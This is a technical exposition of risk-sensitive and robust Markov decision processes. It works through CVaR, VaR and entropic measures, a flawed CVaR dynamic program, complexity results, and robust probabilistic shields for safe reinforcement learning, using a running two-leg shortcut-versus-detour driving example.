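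A worst-case expectation obeys the axioms. The fourth holds because a single q has to be the worst for X + Y, while X and Y can each have their own worst q separately. For the converse, we call a return acceptable if its ρ is at least 0. The axioms imply that sums and positive multiples of acceptable returns are acceptable, so these returns form a convex cone. 𝒬 is then the set of distributions under which every acceptable return has a non-negative mean.

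### CVaR on one leg

The best-known coherent risk measure is CVaR, the average over the worst α fraction of outcomes. With a 3% crash probability, the worst 5% of trips on the shortcut are the 3% that crash and another 2% that don't. The CVaR at 5% is therefore 0.6 × (−1000) + 0.4 × 100 = −560.

The set 𝒬 for CVaR contains every distribution that gives each outcome at most 1/α times its nominal probability. At the 5% level, the worst distribution in 𝒬 multiplies the crash probability by 20, from 3% to 60%. The shortcut's expected return is then 100 − 1100 × 0.6 = −560 again. A CVaR planner takes the detour, and would prefer the shortcut only if its nominal crash probability were below about 0.18%, a twentieth of the usual break-even point.

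Value-at-risk (VaR) cannot be written as a worst-case expectation over a fixed set of distributions because it violates the fourth axiom. For example, two independent shortcuts each have a VaR of 100 at the 5% level, but their sum has a VaR of −900.

A CVaR floor nevertheless implies the same VaR floor. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) defines CVaR at level α as the average of the VaRs at all levels from 0 to α. VaR never falls as the level rises, so this average can't exceed the VaR at α. If a policy's CVaR at 5% is at least b, at most 5% of runs return less than b. This floor may be far below the actual VaR, as it is here, where the VaR is 100. But CVaR takes account of how bad the crash is. If a crash returned −10,000, the CVaR would fall to −5,960.

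### Familiar ambiguity sets as risk measures

The theorem also works in reverse. An ambiguity set for a single step defines a coherent risk measure, provided that every distribution in the set gives zero probability to outcomes that the nominal kernel excludes. For example, Hau and colleagues express the entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) at level α as the worst expectation over a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius −log α. An L1 ball restricted to outcomes that the nominal kernel allows corresponds to a weighted average of a CVaR and the worst outcome.

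The table applies several measures to the shortcut.

| Risk measure | What nature may do | Highest crash probability | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | nothing | 3% | 67 |
| 99.5% CVaR at level 99.5%, 0.5% worst outcome | move within an L1 ball of radius 0.01 | 3.5% | 61.5 |
| CVaR at 50% | multiply any probability by up to 2 | 6% | 34 |
| EVaR at about 98% | move within a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.02 | about 7% | about 23 |
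| Half expectation, half CVaR at 5% | multiply any probability by 0.5 to 10.5 | 31.5% | −246.5 |
| CVaR at 5% | multiply any probability by up to 20 | 60% | −560 |

A robust planner who allows crash probabilities up to 6% computes the same floor as a CVaR planner at the 50% level. Ambiguity sets of ordinary size therefore correspond to mild risk aversion, and the CVaR levels people usually choose correspond to very large ambiguity sets.

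### One budget for the whole journey

On a journey of several steps, the planner can apply CVaR once, to the whole return. The literature calls this "static" risk, a term unrelated to static kernels. With two independent shortcuts, the worst 5% of journeys consist of the 0.09% with two crashes and another 4.91% with one, so the CVaR at 5% is about −920.

In the dual problem, nature has one budget for the entire journey. It can raise the crash probability on the first leg from 3% to 60%. If the vehicle crashes there, nature has used the whole factor of 20 on that branch, and the crash probability on the second leg stays at its nominal 3%. If the vehicle gets through, nature has enough budget left to make a crash on the second leg certain. The expected return is then 0.6 × (−933) + 0.4 × (−900), or about −920.

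*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) states this as a general result. Along any trajectory, nature multiplies each transition probability by some factor, and the product of the factors can't exceed 1/α. The worst expected return under this constraint is the CVaR of the whole return, though in general nature must be free to react to the full history so far. The uncertainty set isn't rectangular, because a large factor at one step leaves less for the next.

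Because of this shared budget, the CVaR planner can take more risk after a crash than before it. Suppose a landslide closes the detour on the first leg, so the vehicle has to take the first shortcut. The planner then takes the detour on the second leg if the vehicle gets through, but the second shortcut if it crashes. This raises the CVaR from −500 to about −496, because a journey with a crash is already in the worst 5%, where only the average counts, and the shortcut's mean of 67 is higher than the detour's 60. Unlike a VaR planner, the CVaR planner still tries to improve the return after a crash.

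### A fresh budget at every step

The alternative is to apply CVaR again at every step:

V(s) = max over a of CVaR_α[ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ].

By duality, this is a robust Bellman equation. Nature can multiply any transition probability by up to 1/α at every step, regardless of its earlier choices, so the ambiguity set is sa-rectangular and robust value iteration can solve the problem with one number per state. On the two shortcuts, nature sets both crash probabilities to 60%, which gives a value of −1120. The chance of two crashes rises from 0.09% to 36%, compared with at most 1.8% under the single budget.

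Step-by-step CVaR is not law-invariant. If the planner learned the outcomes of both legs only at the end of the journey, the problem would have a single step and a value of about −920. The three possible returns have the same probabilities in both cases, so the values differ only because the planner learns the outcomes at different times.

The choice of states matters for the same reason. Suppose the 3% crash probability comes from a 30% chance of ice and a 10% chance of a skid on ice. If the model has a separate state for ice, nature can make the ice certain and then the skid certain. The step-by-step value of the same shortcut then drops from −560 to −1000.

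Chow and colleagues call the step-by-step version very conservative because the worst can happen at every step. But it can also give a higher value than the CVaR of the total return. Suppose the road is icy on 2% of days, when the crash probability is 60%, and dry on the rest, when it is 4%. The vehicle commits to the road, detects whether it is icy, and then drives it. Crashes occur on 5.12% of trips, so both the VaR and the CVaR at 5% are −1000. In the step-by-step calculation, nature can raise the chance of ice only to 40% and the crash probability on a dry road only to 80%, so the value is 0.4 × (−1000) + 0.6 × (−780) = −868.

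More than 5% of trips therefore return less than the computed floor. A step-by-step CVaR is a valid floor for the expected return under every kernel in its rectangular set, but in general it does not bound the VaR or CVaR of the whole return. A designer who wants a guarantee about individual runs can't substitute the step-by-step CVaR just because it is easier to compute.

### A dynamic program that promised too much

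A planner who wants the CVaR of the whole return needs some other way to use dynamic programming. Chow and colleagues started from a decomposition by Pflug and Pichler, which holds for a fixed policy:

CVaR_α(R) = min over ξ of Σ p(s′) ξ(s′) · CVaR_αξ(s′)(R | s′).

Here ξ(s′) is the factor by which nature multiplies the probability of next state s′. It lies between 0 and 1/α, and the new probabilities must sum to 1. The risk level in each branch becomes αξ(s′). On the two shortcuts, a crash on the first leg has a factor of 20, which raises the level to 100%. CVaR at 100% is the ordinary mean. After a safe first leg, the level is about 2.06%.

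To find the best policy, they added the risk level y to the state and put a maximum over actions into the recursion:

V(s, y) = max over a of min over ξ of Σ P(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′, yξ(s′)) ].

The method was attractive because, as with VaR, y stays between 0 and 1. One run of the algorithm would also give the best policy for every risk level. The paper gave optimality proofs and error bounds, and many later algorithms built on the method.

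In 2023, Hau and colleagues showed with a one-step example that the program can give the wrong answer, however finely the planner divides the range of risk levels. The process starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first, a risky action yields −50 with probability 40% and 100 with probability 60%, and a safe action yields 0. In the second, the only action yields 10. The level is α = 50%.

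- **Safe action:** the return is 0 or 10 with equal probability, so the CVaR is 0.
- **Risky action:** the worst half consists of a 20% chance of −50 and a 30% chance of 10, so the CVaR is −14.

The true optimum is 0, but the program returns 4. Let ζ be the probability that nature gives to the first state. Against the safe action, the value is 10 − 10ζ, and nature picks ζ = 1 to get 0. Against the risky action, the value is the larger of 10 − 60ζ and 90ζ − 50, and nature picks ζ = 0.4 to get −14.

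The program lets the controller choose its action after nature has fixed ζ. If nature picks 1, the controller takes the risky action and gets 40. If nature picks 0.4, the controller takes the safe action and gets 6. Nature's best choice is then ζ = 0.6, where both actions give 4. But ζ exists only in the calculation, so a real controller can't observe it and react.

In general, the program takes the minimum over ξ of the maximum over policies, instead of the maximum over policies of the minimum over ξ. This swap can raise the result but never lower it, so any error makes the reported floor too high and the policy look safer than it is. In the example, the two actions tie at ζ = 0.6, so the program may return the risky action, with a reported floor of 4 and a true CVaR of −14. The corresponding program for VaR avoids the problem because it maximises over both policies and risk levels, and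 the order of two maximisations doesn't affect the result.

Hau and colleagues suggest that the error went unnoticed because the decomposition is correct for evaluating a fixed policy. Their finding affects several later algorithms and at least one application to motion planning for automated vehicles. They also found that a similar published decomposition of EVaR fails even for a fixed policy. They corrected the formula for fixed policies, but the corrected version still fails when the planner optimises the policy.

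Godbout and Durand examined how the program evaluates policies whose actions depend on the running risk level, to find the cause of the known failures. In the true CVaR, nature reweights whole histories, while in the program it reweights one transition at a time. The two values agree only if the risk levels along each history satisfy a set of consistency constraints, and for the policies in the known failures these constraints contradict one another. The program's value for a policy is always an upper bound on that policy's true CVaR.

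Godbout and Durand also prove that in some MDPs no single policy is optimal at every starting risk level, so a better algorithm can't find one. The example of Hau and colleagues already suggests the difficulty. With a starting level of 100%, the controller reaches the first state at level 100%, and the risky action is best because its mean is 40. With a starting level of 50%, nature's best reply to the safe action also leads to the first state at level 100%, but now the safe action is best. Godbout and Durand therefore recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest. Their analysis covers deterministic policies and a fixed number of steps.

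Older methods that track accumulated reward are unaffected. They use another formula for CVaR:

CVaR_α(R) = max over z of { z − (1/α) · E[ max(z − R, 0) ] }.

The planner can maximise over the policy and z in either order. For a fixed z, minimising the expected shortfall below z is an ordinary MDP if the state includes the reward collected so far. On the two-leg journey at the 5% level, two detours with z = 120 have no shortfall and give 120. One shortcut with z = 160 has an expected shortfall of 33 and gives 160 − 20 × 33 = −500. This approach needs a larger state, as VaR planning does to include the remaining goal.

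### When the two problems coincide

Osogami proved the step-by-step equivalence in the 2012 paper *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*. He calls a risk-averse and a robust MDP equivalent if they have the same states and the same optimal action in every state, whatever the parameters. Step-by-step CVaR at level α is equivalent to a robust MDP in which nature can multiply transition probabilities by up to 1/α. This equivalence requires the reward to be a known function of the current state and action. If the reward is random, nature must also be able to distort its distribution.

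Osogami extends the result to weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. The ambiguity set then limits the total probability of any group of next states with nominal probability t to at most g(t), where g is a concave function. For plain CVaR, g(t) is the smaller of t/α and 1. The motivation is that plain CVaR has only one parameter, α. With a low α, the worst-case distribution can give good outcomes zero probability, while a high α barely raises the probability of bad ones.

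Bäuerle and Glauner prove a more general version that allows infinitely many states and rewards that depend on the next state, as when a crash determines both the reward and the next state. Applying a law-invariant coherent risk measure at every step gives the same optimal value as a game in which nature picks a distribution from 𝒬 at each step, after seeing the state and action. The main conditions are that the random disturbances are independent across steps, the risk measure has the continuity property mentioned above, and rewards don't grow too fast for the discount factor.

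For a fixed policy, this value is also a coherent risk measure of the total return, but the set of distributions that defines the measure generally depends on the policy. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures* (Bäuerle and Glauner, 2020) identifies cases where the same set works for every policy. Roughly, the state must be a single number, and a worse disturbance must lead to a worse state whatever the controller does. Nature then distorts the disturbance's distribution in the same way at every step, so the robust problem becomes an ordinary MDP with a pessimistic distribution.

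In one of their applications, the owner of a wind turbine with a battery promises an amount of energy before each period and pays a penalty for any shortage. Less wind is always worse, so if the ambiguity set contains a distribution with less wind than all the others, that distribution is always the worst case. The two shortcuts work the same way, since a crash is bad on either leg and the worst case always has a crash probability of 60%. But even in these cases, applying a risk measure at each step isn't the same as applying it to the total return. For the two shortcuts, applying CVaR at each step gives −1120, whereas applying it to the total return gives about −920.

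Exponential utility is an exception. The entropic risk measure −(1/θ) log E[e^(−θR)] has the tower property, so applying it at every step of an undiscounted problem gives the same value as applying it once to the whole return. Osogami shows that this measure corresponds to a robust MDP in which nature may choose any distribution over the possible next states, with a penalty proportional to that distribution's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the nominal one. With θ = 0.001, the shortcut is worth about 42 and two independent shortcuts about 83, by either method.

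The entropic measure is law-invariant and easy to compute, but it is not coherent, because doubling all the rewards changes how cautious the planner is. Its parameter θ is also harder to interpret than a probability level.

### Does risk aversion protect against a wrong model?

Chow and colleagues present CVaR as a unified framework for planning under chance variation and model error. Their equivalence guarantees that if the true kernel lies within nature's budget, the expected return is at least the CVaR the planner computed under the nominal kernel. On one leg at the 5% level, the guarantee holds for every crash probability up to 60%.

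However, the guarantee applies only to the mean. If the true crash probability is 6%, the shortcut's CVaR at 5% is −1000, well below the computed −560. Nature's budget can cover either bad luck under the right model or an error in the model's mean, but not both in full.

CVaR also offers no protection against outcomes that the model rules out, as the grid experiment of Löhr and colleagues showed.

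The protection against a persistent error also shrinks as the journey gets longer. Suppose the journey has 100 independent shortcuts, each with a nominal crash probability of 3%. The worst 5% of journeys have about 6.9 crashes on average, so the CVaR of the whole return is about 2,400. If the true crash probability is the same on every leg, the expected return stays above this CVaR only if that probability is below about 6.9%, compared with 60% for a single leg. Chance variation largely averages out over many legs, which moves the CVaR closer to the nominal mean, but a model error repeated on every leg does not average out.

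With 10,000 shortcuts, the protection covers crash probabilities only up to about 3.35%. The CVaR of the total is then about 631,000, compared with 600,000 for 10,000 detours, so the risk-averse planner prefers taking every shortcut to taking every detour. If the true crash probability is 6%, the expected total from the shortcuts is 340,000.

Applying CVaR at every step keeps the limit at 60% on every leg, but the floor for 100 shortcuts is then −56,000. This version has the opposite fault, because it guards against errors that the planner may have good grounds to rule out. After 300 crashes in 10,000 test trips, the planner can be 95% confident that the crash probability is below about 3.3%. After 3 crashes in 100 trips, that bound is about 7.5%. In both cases α lets nature multiply the crash probability by up to 20, because α is set by the planner's attitude to bad luck and not by how well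 the planner knows the road.

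## Guarding against bad luck and a wrong model together

A planner who wants protection against both a wrong kernel and an unlucky run can ask for both at once: for every kernel in the ambiguity set, the return is at least b with probability at least 1 − α. The highest b that a policy can promise in this way is its worst-case VaR,

min over P in 𝒫 of VaR_α(R | π, P).

If the set comes from data, the guarantee involves two percentages. Suppose a Bayesian planner gives 95% credence to the set containing the true kernel, and α is 5%. The chance that the return falls below the floor is then at most 9.75%, which is 5% for the set not containing the true kernel, plus 5% of the remaining 95% for a bad run.

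### Turning an event into a reward

A probability is an expectation, so robust value iteration can compute the worst-case probability of an event if the planner replaces the ordinary rewards with a single reward of 1 if the event occurs. Two events are useful for safety.

One is that the return reaches a target. As in VaR planning under a known kernel, the state then has to include the amount λ still to collect. If F_t(s, λ) is the lowest worst-case probability of missing the target from step t onward, then

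F_t(s, λ) = min over a of max over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · F_{t+1}(s′, λ − r(s, a, s′)).

The only change from the known-kernel version is the maximum over p. The worst-case VaR at level α is the highest starting target for which F is at most α.

The other event is that the vehicle never enters an unsafe state. This needs no running total. Let β(s) be the lowest worst-case probability of ever entering an unsafe state from s. It is 1 in the unsafe states, and elsewhere

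β(s) = min over a of max over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) β(s′).

There is no discounting here, so the contraction argument for robust value iteration fails and the equation can have several solutions. For example, at a safe parking place where the vehicle stays for ever, any value of β satisfies the equation, although the true risk is zero. The right solution is the smallest one, and iterating from zero approaches it from below, so a planner who stops early understates the risk. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* by using only tables that another iteration would not raise in any state. Because the operator is monotone, any such table is an upper bound on the risk.

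Both recursions let nature choose a new distribution at every step. This made no difference for expected returns over a rectangular set, but it can for probabilities. Suppose the ambiguity set for a job's daily pay contains a certain 0, an equal chance of +1 or −1, and every mixture of the two. The operator needs a nonnegative total over two days. Under any fixed mixture, the chance of a negative total is at most one third. If nature can react to the running total, it can choose the equal chance of +1 or −1 on the first day and, after a loss, a certain 0 on the second, which raises the chance of a negative total to one half. The expected total is zero in every case. The computed floor is valid for a fixed kernel, but it may be lower than necessary.

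### Two legs with an uncertain crash probability

This complication doesn't arise on the two-leg journey, because the highest crash probability is the worst one regardless of what the vehicle has collected so far. The table gives the worst-case probability of at least one crash for two ambiguity sets.

| Plan | Return without a crash | Crash probability up to 3.5% per shortcut | Up to 6% per shortcut |
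|---|---|---|---|
| Two detours | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| One shortcut | 160 | 3.5% | 6% |
| Two shortcuts | 200 | 6.9% | 11.6% |

With the smaller set, the highest return that can be guaranteed with 95% probability is 160, by taking one shortcut. With the larger set, only taking two detours gives a 95% guarantee, and the guaranteed return is 120.

A planner who maximises the worst-case mean over the smaller set takes both shortcuts, because each is worth at least 61.5. That plan has a guaranteed mean of 123 but can lose 900 or more on 6.9% of journeys. Taking only one shortcut keeps the 95% promise and lowers the guaranteed mean by just 1.5, to 121.5.

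The guarantee of 160 holds as long as the crash probability is at most 5%. Three crashes in a hundred test trips don't establish that, because the 95% upper bound on the crash probability was about 7.5%. About 350 trips with the same crash rate would. The mean-based planner needed about 2,400 trips to justify the shortcut, because its threshold of 3.64% is much closer to the observed 3%. The quantile threshold is easier to meet partly because it doesn't depend on how bad a crash is.

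Scoring the VaR planner on avoiding a crash instead of meeting the target also removes its incentive to take extra risks after a crash, since no later reward can make up for the crash. But the planner still has no incentive to be careful after the first crash.

### What a floor on the mean implies for single runs

By itself, a robust floor on the mean implies nothing about single runs, because a tiny chance of an enormous gain can support any mean. If the return can't exceed a known maximum M, Markov's inequality gives a bound. It limits how often a non-negative quantity, here the shortfall M − R, can be large compared with its mean. With a guaranteed mean of m, at most a fraction α of runs can return less than

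M − (M − m)/α.

For the plan with one shortcut, M is 160 and m is 121.5, so the floor at the 5% level is 160 − 38.5/0.05 = −610. The true worst-case VaR is 160. No higher floor can be guaranteed from M and m alone, because a return of −610 on 5% of runs and 160 on the rest has the same mean and maximum. To get the higher floor, the planner has to use the transition model again and compute the probability directly.

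### Sets fixed by a mean and a variance

Another way to describe an unknown distribution is by its mean μ and standard deviation σ alone. Over all distributions with those two values, the worst-case VaR and the worst-case CVaR are the same number:

μ − σ · √((1 − α)/α).

To see why, suppose the worst α fraction of outcomes averages μ − d. The other outcomes must then average μ + dα/(1 − α) to keep the mean at μ, and the gap between these two averages alone contributes d²α/(1 − α) to the variance. So d can't exceed σ√((1 − α)/α), which bounds the CVaR from below. VaR is never lower than CVaR, so the bound holds for VaR too. A distribution with only two outcomes, the lower one having a probability just above α, can come arbitrarily close to the bound. Its worst α fraction of outcomes all have the same value, so its VaR and CVaR are equal.

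Zymler, Kuhn and Rustem proved a more general version in 2013. For a loss that depends on several random quantities with known means and covariances, the worst-case VaR and worst-case CVaR are equal if the loss is a concave or quadratic function of those quantities and nothing else restricts their distribution. A worst-case CVaR constraint can then replace the worst-case chance constraint exactly, and it is usually easier to handle.

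The equality between worst-case VaR and worst-case CVaR doesn't carry over to ambiguity sets of transition kernels. On the one-leg shortcut with a crash probability of up to 3.5%, the worst-case VaR at 5% is 100 and the worst-case CVaR is −670. The moment-based floor can also be very low. At a known 3% crash probability, the shortcut has a mean return of 67 and a standard deviation of about 188, which gives a floor of about −751. The distribution that gives this floor returns about 110 on good trips, more than the shortcut ever returns.

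### Robust MDPs as stochastic games

For the mean return, the robust Bellman equation can be read as a game against nature. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) proves that robust MDPs and two-player stochastic games are equivalent for every law-invariant risk measure. The result requires an sa-rectangular uncertainty set in which each 𝒫(s, a) is a polytope, given as a list of its corners. Nature may choose a new distribution at every step, after seeing the state and the action.

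The construction splits each step in two. The controller picks an action, and then the opponent picks a corner of the polytope. The opponent can produce any distribution in the set by randomising over corners. Rewards arrive only every second step, so a fixed horizon doubles, a long-run average halves, and a discount factor of γ becomes √γ. Each pair of strategies produces the same distribution of returns in both models, apart from a constant scale factor. A solution to one problem therefore also solves the other for any law-invariant measure.

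Latha and colleagues use the equivalence to determine how hard it is to decide whether a controller can guarantee a given value. They consider the mean, the mean minus a variance penalty, CVaR and the entropic measure. Their benchmark is the problem of deciding whether one player in a simple stochastic game can reach a target with probability above one half. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem, but it is probably not NP-hard, since it belongs to both NP and coNP.

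| Return | Controller sees the state | Controller sees only part of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Total, fixed horizon | no new result | PSPACE-hard but decidable |
| Total, no time limit | at least as hard as simple stochastic games | undecidable |
| Long-run average | at least as hard as simple stochastic games | undecidable |
| Discounted | at least as hard as simple stochastic games, for the mean | values can be approximated; deciding whether the value exceeds a threshold is undecidable for the mean and CVaR |

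The second row applies directly to safety. If reaching the destination unharmed earns a reward of 1, the mean total reward is the probability of arriving unharmed. Deciding exactly whether the worst-case probability exceeds a threshold is therefore at least as hard as solving a simple stochastic game. In the discounted case, this hardness is compatible with the speed of robust value iteration because γ is part of the input and can be extremely close to 1.

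The equivalence also covers VaR because VaR is law-invariant, though it isn't one of the four measures. The undecidability proof for totals and averages applies to VaR too, since the proof requires only a measure that never falls, and sometimes rises, as success becomes more likely. For mean-variance and CVaR objectives in robust MDPs, Latha and colleagues leave open an upper bound on the problem's complexity. They would also like to go beyond sa-rectangular sets.

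### Limits on the worst-case expected cost

Engineers rarely want to maximise safety alone. A robust constrained MDP optimises the worst-case expected return while keeping a separate worst-case expected cost below a limit. A limit on expected cost implies little about the cost of any single run.

With a known kernel, the planner can put a price on the cost, subtract it from the reward, and solve an ordinary MDP. The right price exists because the achievable combinations of expected reward and expected cost form a convex set. In the robust version, the kernel that is worst for the reward may differ from the one that is worst for the cost, and both can change with the policy. The convexity is lost, and pricing may fail to find the best policy. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, therefore minimise

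max{ J₀/λ, J₁ − b },

where J₀ is the worst-case expected value of the main objective, written as a cost, J₁ is the worst-case expected safety cost, and b is its limit. When a policy breaks the limit by a clear margin and λ is large, the second term is the larger one and the algorithm reduces the safety cost. Otherwise it improves the main objective. They prove that the method gets within ε of the best policy, without breaking the limit, after a number of steps of order 1/ε². This assumes that the best policy meets the limit with some room to spare and that the planner knows how much. Without that knowledge, the method takes of order 1/ε⁴ steps and may exceed the limit by ε.

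The proof also assumes that γp(s′) is strictly less than the nominal p̄(s′) for every kernel in the set and every next state. With γ = 0.99, a nominal crash probability of 3% can then rise only to about 3.03%, so the set gives hardly any protection against a wrong model. Ganguly and colleagues didn't enforce this condition in their experiments, so their good results don't depend on the theorem.

On a river-swimming task with a cost limit of 42.5, the paper's best policy had an expected cost of 42.2. An earlier method that searches over possible objective values earned higher rewards, but its expected cost was above the limit, between 44.8 and 48.1. A second test used CartPole, where a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, with random disturbances and a cost limit of 200. A non-robust method had an average cost of 295. Two versions of the paper's method had average costs of 178 and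 198, for almost the same reward, and a robust version of an older method had 213.

An average cost of 178 meets a limit of 200, but by Markov's inequality up to 89% of runs could still reach the limit. A designer can instead constrain the probability of entering an unsafe state by assigning a cost of 1 to the first entry, but discounting makes the expected cost understate that probability. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 100 adds only 0.37 to the discounted cost of a run.

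### Three ways to account for risk over a journey

Directly limiting the worst-case probability of harm avoids both problems, but the planner must track how much risk the policy has already used. For example, the two-leg journey could have a limit of 5%, with crash probabilities of up to 3.5%.

In *Robust optimal policies for Markov decision processes with safety-threshold constraints*, Dimitrova, Fu and Topcu (2016) add up the worst-case risk of each action along a path. They store the sum in the state and rule out any action that could push it over the limit. The sum for two shortcuts is 7%, which is over the limit, so the vehicle takes only one. The method is safe because the sum is never below the true risk. But the sum can be far above the true risk, because it counts each risk in full even when the vehicle is unlikely to get that far. In one of their examples, a policy has a worst-case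 risk of 51% and a sum of 60%, so a limit of 55% excludes it even though it earns more than the policy the method picks. If a path can return to a risky state repeatedly, the sum can be infinite while the true risk is 10%.

Their method also misses the benefit of randomising. In another example, with a 5% limit on risk, the best deterministic policy reaches the goal 30% of the time. Choosing between that policy and a riskier one by coin toss raises this to about 60%, with an overall risk of 4.9%. Randomising can help a planner who maximises expected reward under a limit on risk, but not one who only maximises VaR.

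Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use a shield, a filter between a learning program and its environment that blocks actions that are too dangerous. The shield stores a budget, which is the probability of harm that the policy may still use, starting at 5%. Before each action, it assigns a budget to every possible next state. No budget may be lower than that state's β, and the worst-case average of the budgets can't exceed the current one. A crash uses a budget of 1, so after a safe first shortcut the remaining budget is at most (5 − 3.5)/96.5, about 1.55%. The vehicle then can't take a second shortcut with certainty, but it can take one with probability 44%, which brings the total risk to 5%.

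Every policy the shield allows is provably safe for all kernels in the set. If β is exact and some technical conditions hold, then for every safe policy, the shield also allows an equivalent one. But after a violation the budget is 1, and the shield no longer blocks anything.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler shield without a budget. It allows an action if the worst-case probability of harm is below the limit, assuming that the controller takes the safest actions from then on. Each shortcut passes this test because the calculation assumes that a detour follows, so the vehicle may take both, for a risk of 6.9%. On ten such legs the risk can reach 30%, even though the shield has a 5% limit and works as designed. Galesloot and colleagues state that the shield ignores past risk, which keeps the computation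 manageable. Their theorem guarantees that each allowed action can be part of a safe plan, but not that the policy as a whole stays within the limit.

### Intervals learned from data

Both shields use interval MDPs, in which each transition probability lies between a lower and an upper limit. The limits come from confidence intervals for the observed frequencies. The resulting uncertainty sets are sa-rectangular, and the worst distribution is easy to find. It gives each next state its lower limit, then adds the remaining probability to the most dangerous states first, up to their upper limits.

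A state that never appeared in the data can still have a positive upper limit on its probability, so the intervals protect against unseen crashes as long as the planner lists them as possible. Galesloot and colleagues assume that the planner knows which transitions can occur. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also treat the case where this is unknown, but then require a minimum probability for any transition that exists. This assumption is awkward for rare accidents, because a minimum of 1% rules out any hazard with a probability of 0.5%.

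### How the shields performed

Galesloot and colleagues tested their shield on policies learned from a fixed dataset. The four tasks were a set of random MDPs, a boat near a waterfall, a frozen lake with holes, and a maze with two moving ghosts, like Pacman. The limit on harm was 1% in the maze and 20% elsewhere, and each experiment had 1,000 runs. Shielding raised the average return mainly when data were scarce. In the maze, the ten worst of the 1,000 shielded policies had a higher average return than the average unshielded policy at every dataset size. These results concern each policy's expected return, so "worst" refers to bad luck with the data, not bad luck on a single trip. Galesloot and colleagues don't report violation rates. In these tasks, a negative return shows that there is a risk of harm, but a positive return doesn't rule it out.

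Hamel-De le Court and colleagues measured how often runs met the safety requirement. They used two versions each of three tasks:

- **Media streaming:** keep a buffer filled without using the fast download too often, or without letting a danger level rise too high. The requirement was a success probability of 50%.
- **Grid with bombs:** avoid the bombs with probability 50%, or, after stepping on one, get to a medic within ten steps and stay there for another, with probability 99%.
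- **Pacman:** collect coins and avoid a ghost with probability 95%, or 50% when moves can slip.

The robust shields met the required rate in all of these. Shields built from the single best estimate of each probability earned high rewards but often fell short of the required rate with small and medium samples. This difference is the clearest evidence here that the ambiguity set helps, since the two kinds of shield differ mainly in whether they allow for estimation error. However, the check is coarse for the strict requirements, because each rate comes from 45 episodes, 15 from each of three training runs. A policy that fails 5% of the time would get through 45 episodes without a failure about one time in ten. With too little data, the robust approach sometimes produced no shield, because no policy was safe for every kernel in the set.

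In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) let the program learn the intervals while it acts, and recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield has no budget and looks a fixed number of steps ahead. They used PRISM to calculate the final policies' violation probabilities instead of counting failures. The table gives the average violation probability and reward over 100 training runs, for a limit of 5%.

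| Task | 25 steps ahead | 100 steps ahead | 200 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoiding another | 8.3%; 14.9 | 8.3%; 14.9 | 8.3%; 14.9 |
| Ant passing a predator | 4.2%; 5.7 | 4.4%; 5.3 | 3.1%; 5.3 |
| Grid with sinkholes | 3.7%; 56.3 | 3.7%; 57.1 | 3.6%; 57.2 |
| Crossroads | 40.1%; 9.6 | 0.0%; 5.1 | 0.0%; 5.1 |
| Flight near a gravity well | 21.5%; 22.2 | 4.0%; 8.3 | 1.5%; 1.2 |

The crossroads task offers a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at each of 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the program took the risky road and came to harm on 40% of trips. With a lookahead of 100 steps, it took the safe road. In the gravity task, a longer lookahead reduced the risk but also eliminated most of the reward.

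The aircraft policies broke the 5% limit at every lookahead. The default method for learning the intervals has no statistical guarantee, so the true kernel may lie outside the set. When no action meets the limit, which happened often in this task, the shield allows actions nearly as safe as the safest one. Brorholt and colleagues found that the program visited profitable states more often, which narrowed the intervals for those states and made the states look safer than unexplored alternatives. The shield then kept the aircraft on a mediocre route. Recomputing the shield every 250 episodes raised the violation probability to 12.9%, while waiting 2,000 episodes lowered it to 7.0%.

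## What each approach assumes in safety-critical control

No one could tell from the aircraft shield's calculation whether its learned intervals contained the true transition kernel. All three kinds of floor similarly depend on facts about the environment that their calculations can't confirm. For example, the robust floor in the table assumes a rectangular ambiguity set.

| Assumption | Robust floor | Quantile floor | Percentile floor | Could data reveal a failure? |
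|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the kernel | a set of plausible kernels | one exact kernel | a probability distribution over kernels | yes, but slowly for rare events |
| Coverage of the true kernel | the set contains it | the failure probability under it is at most α | the prior gives it reasonable weight | yes, where the controller collects data |
| Stability over time | the kernel may change within the set | the kernel is fixed, or varies independently around a fixed mean | the kernel is the same in testing and use | yes, with a delay |
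| A state that captures all that matters | hidden causes keep every step within the set | steps are independent, given the state | as for the quantile floor | yes, if failures cluster |
| A reward that prices harm correctly | the size of every loss matters | only the line between success and failure matters | the size of every loss matters | no |
| Horizon and discount | late harm gets enough weight | one "run" is the period that people care about | late harm gets enough weight | no, but the operator can check |

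### How the assumptions fail

If the true kernel is worse than the planner assumed, the robust floor fails gradually. On the one-leg journey, each percentage point of crash risk above the ambiguity set's upper limit lowers the expected return by 11. The quantile floor fails abruptly when the crash probability exceeds α. The percentile floor depends on the prior. If the prior rules out the true crash probability, the posterior will too, however much data is collected.

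Data can expose these errors, but on a dangerous road, collecting enough data involves repeated crashes. Suppose the ambiguity set includes crash probabilities only up to 3.5%, and the true probability is 6%. A test with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% needs about 400 trips to have an 80% chance of detecting the error, and about 24 of those trips will end in a crash.

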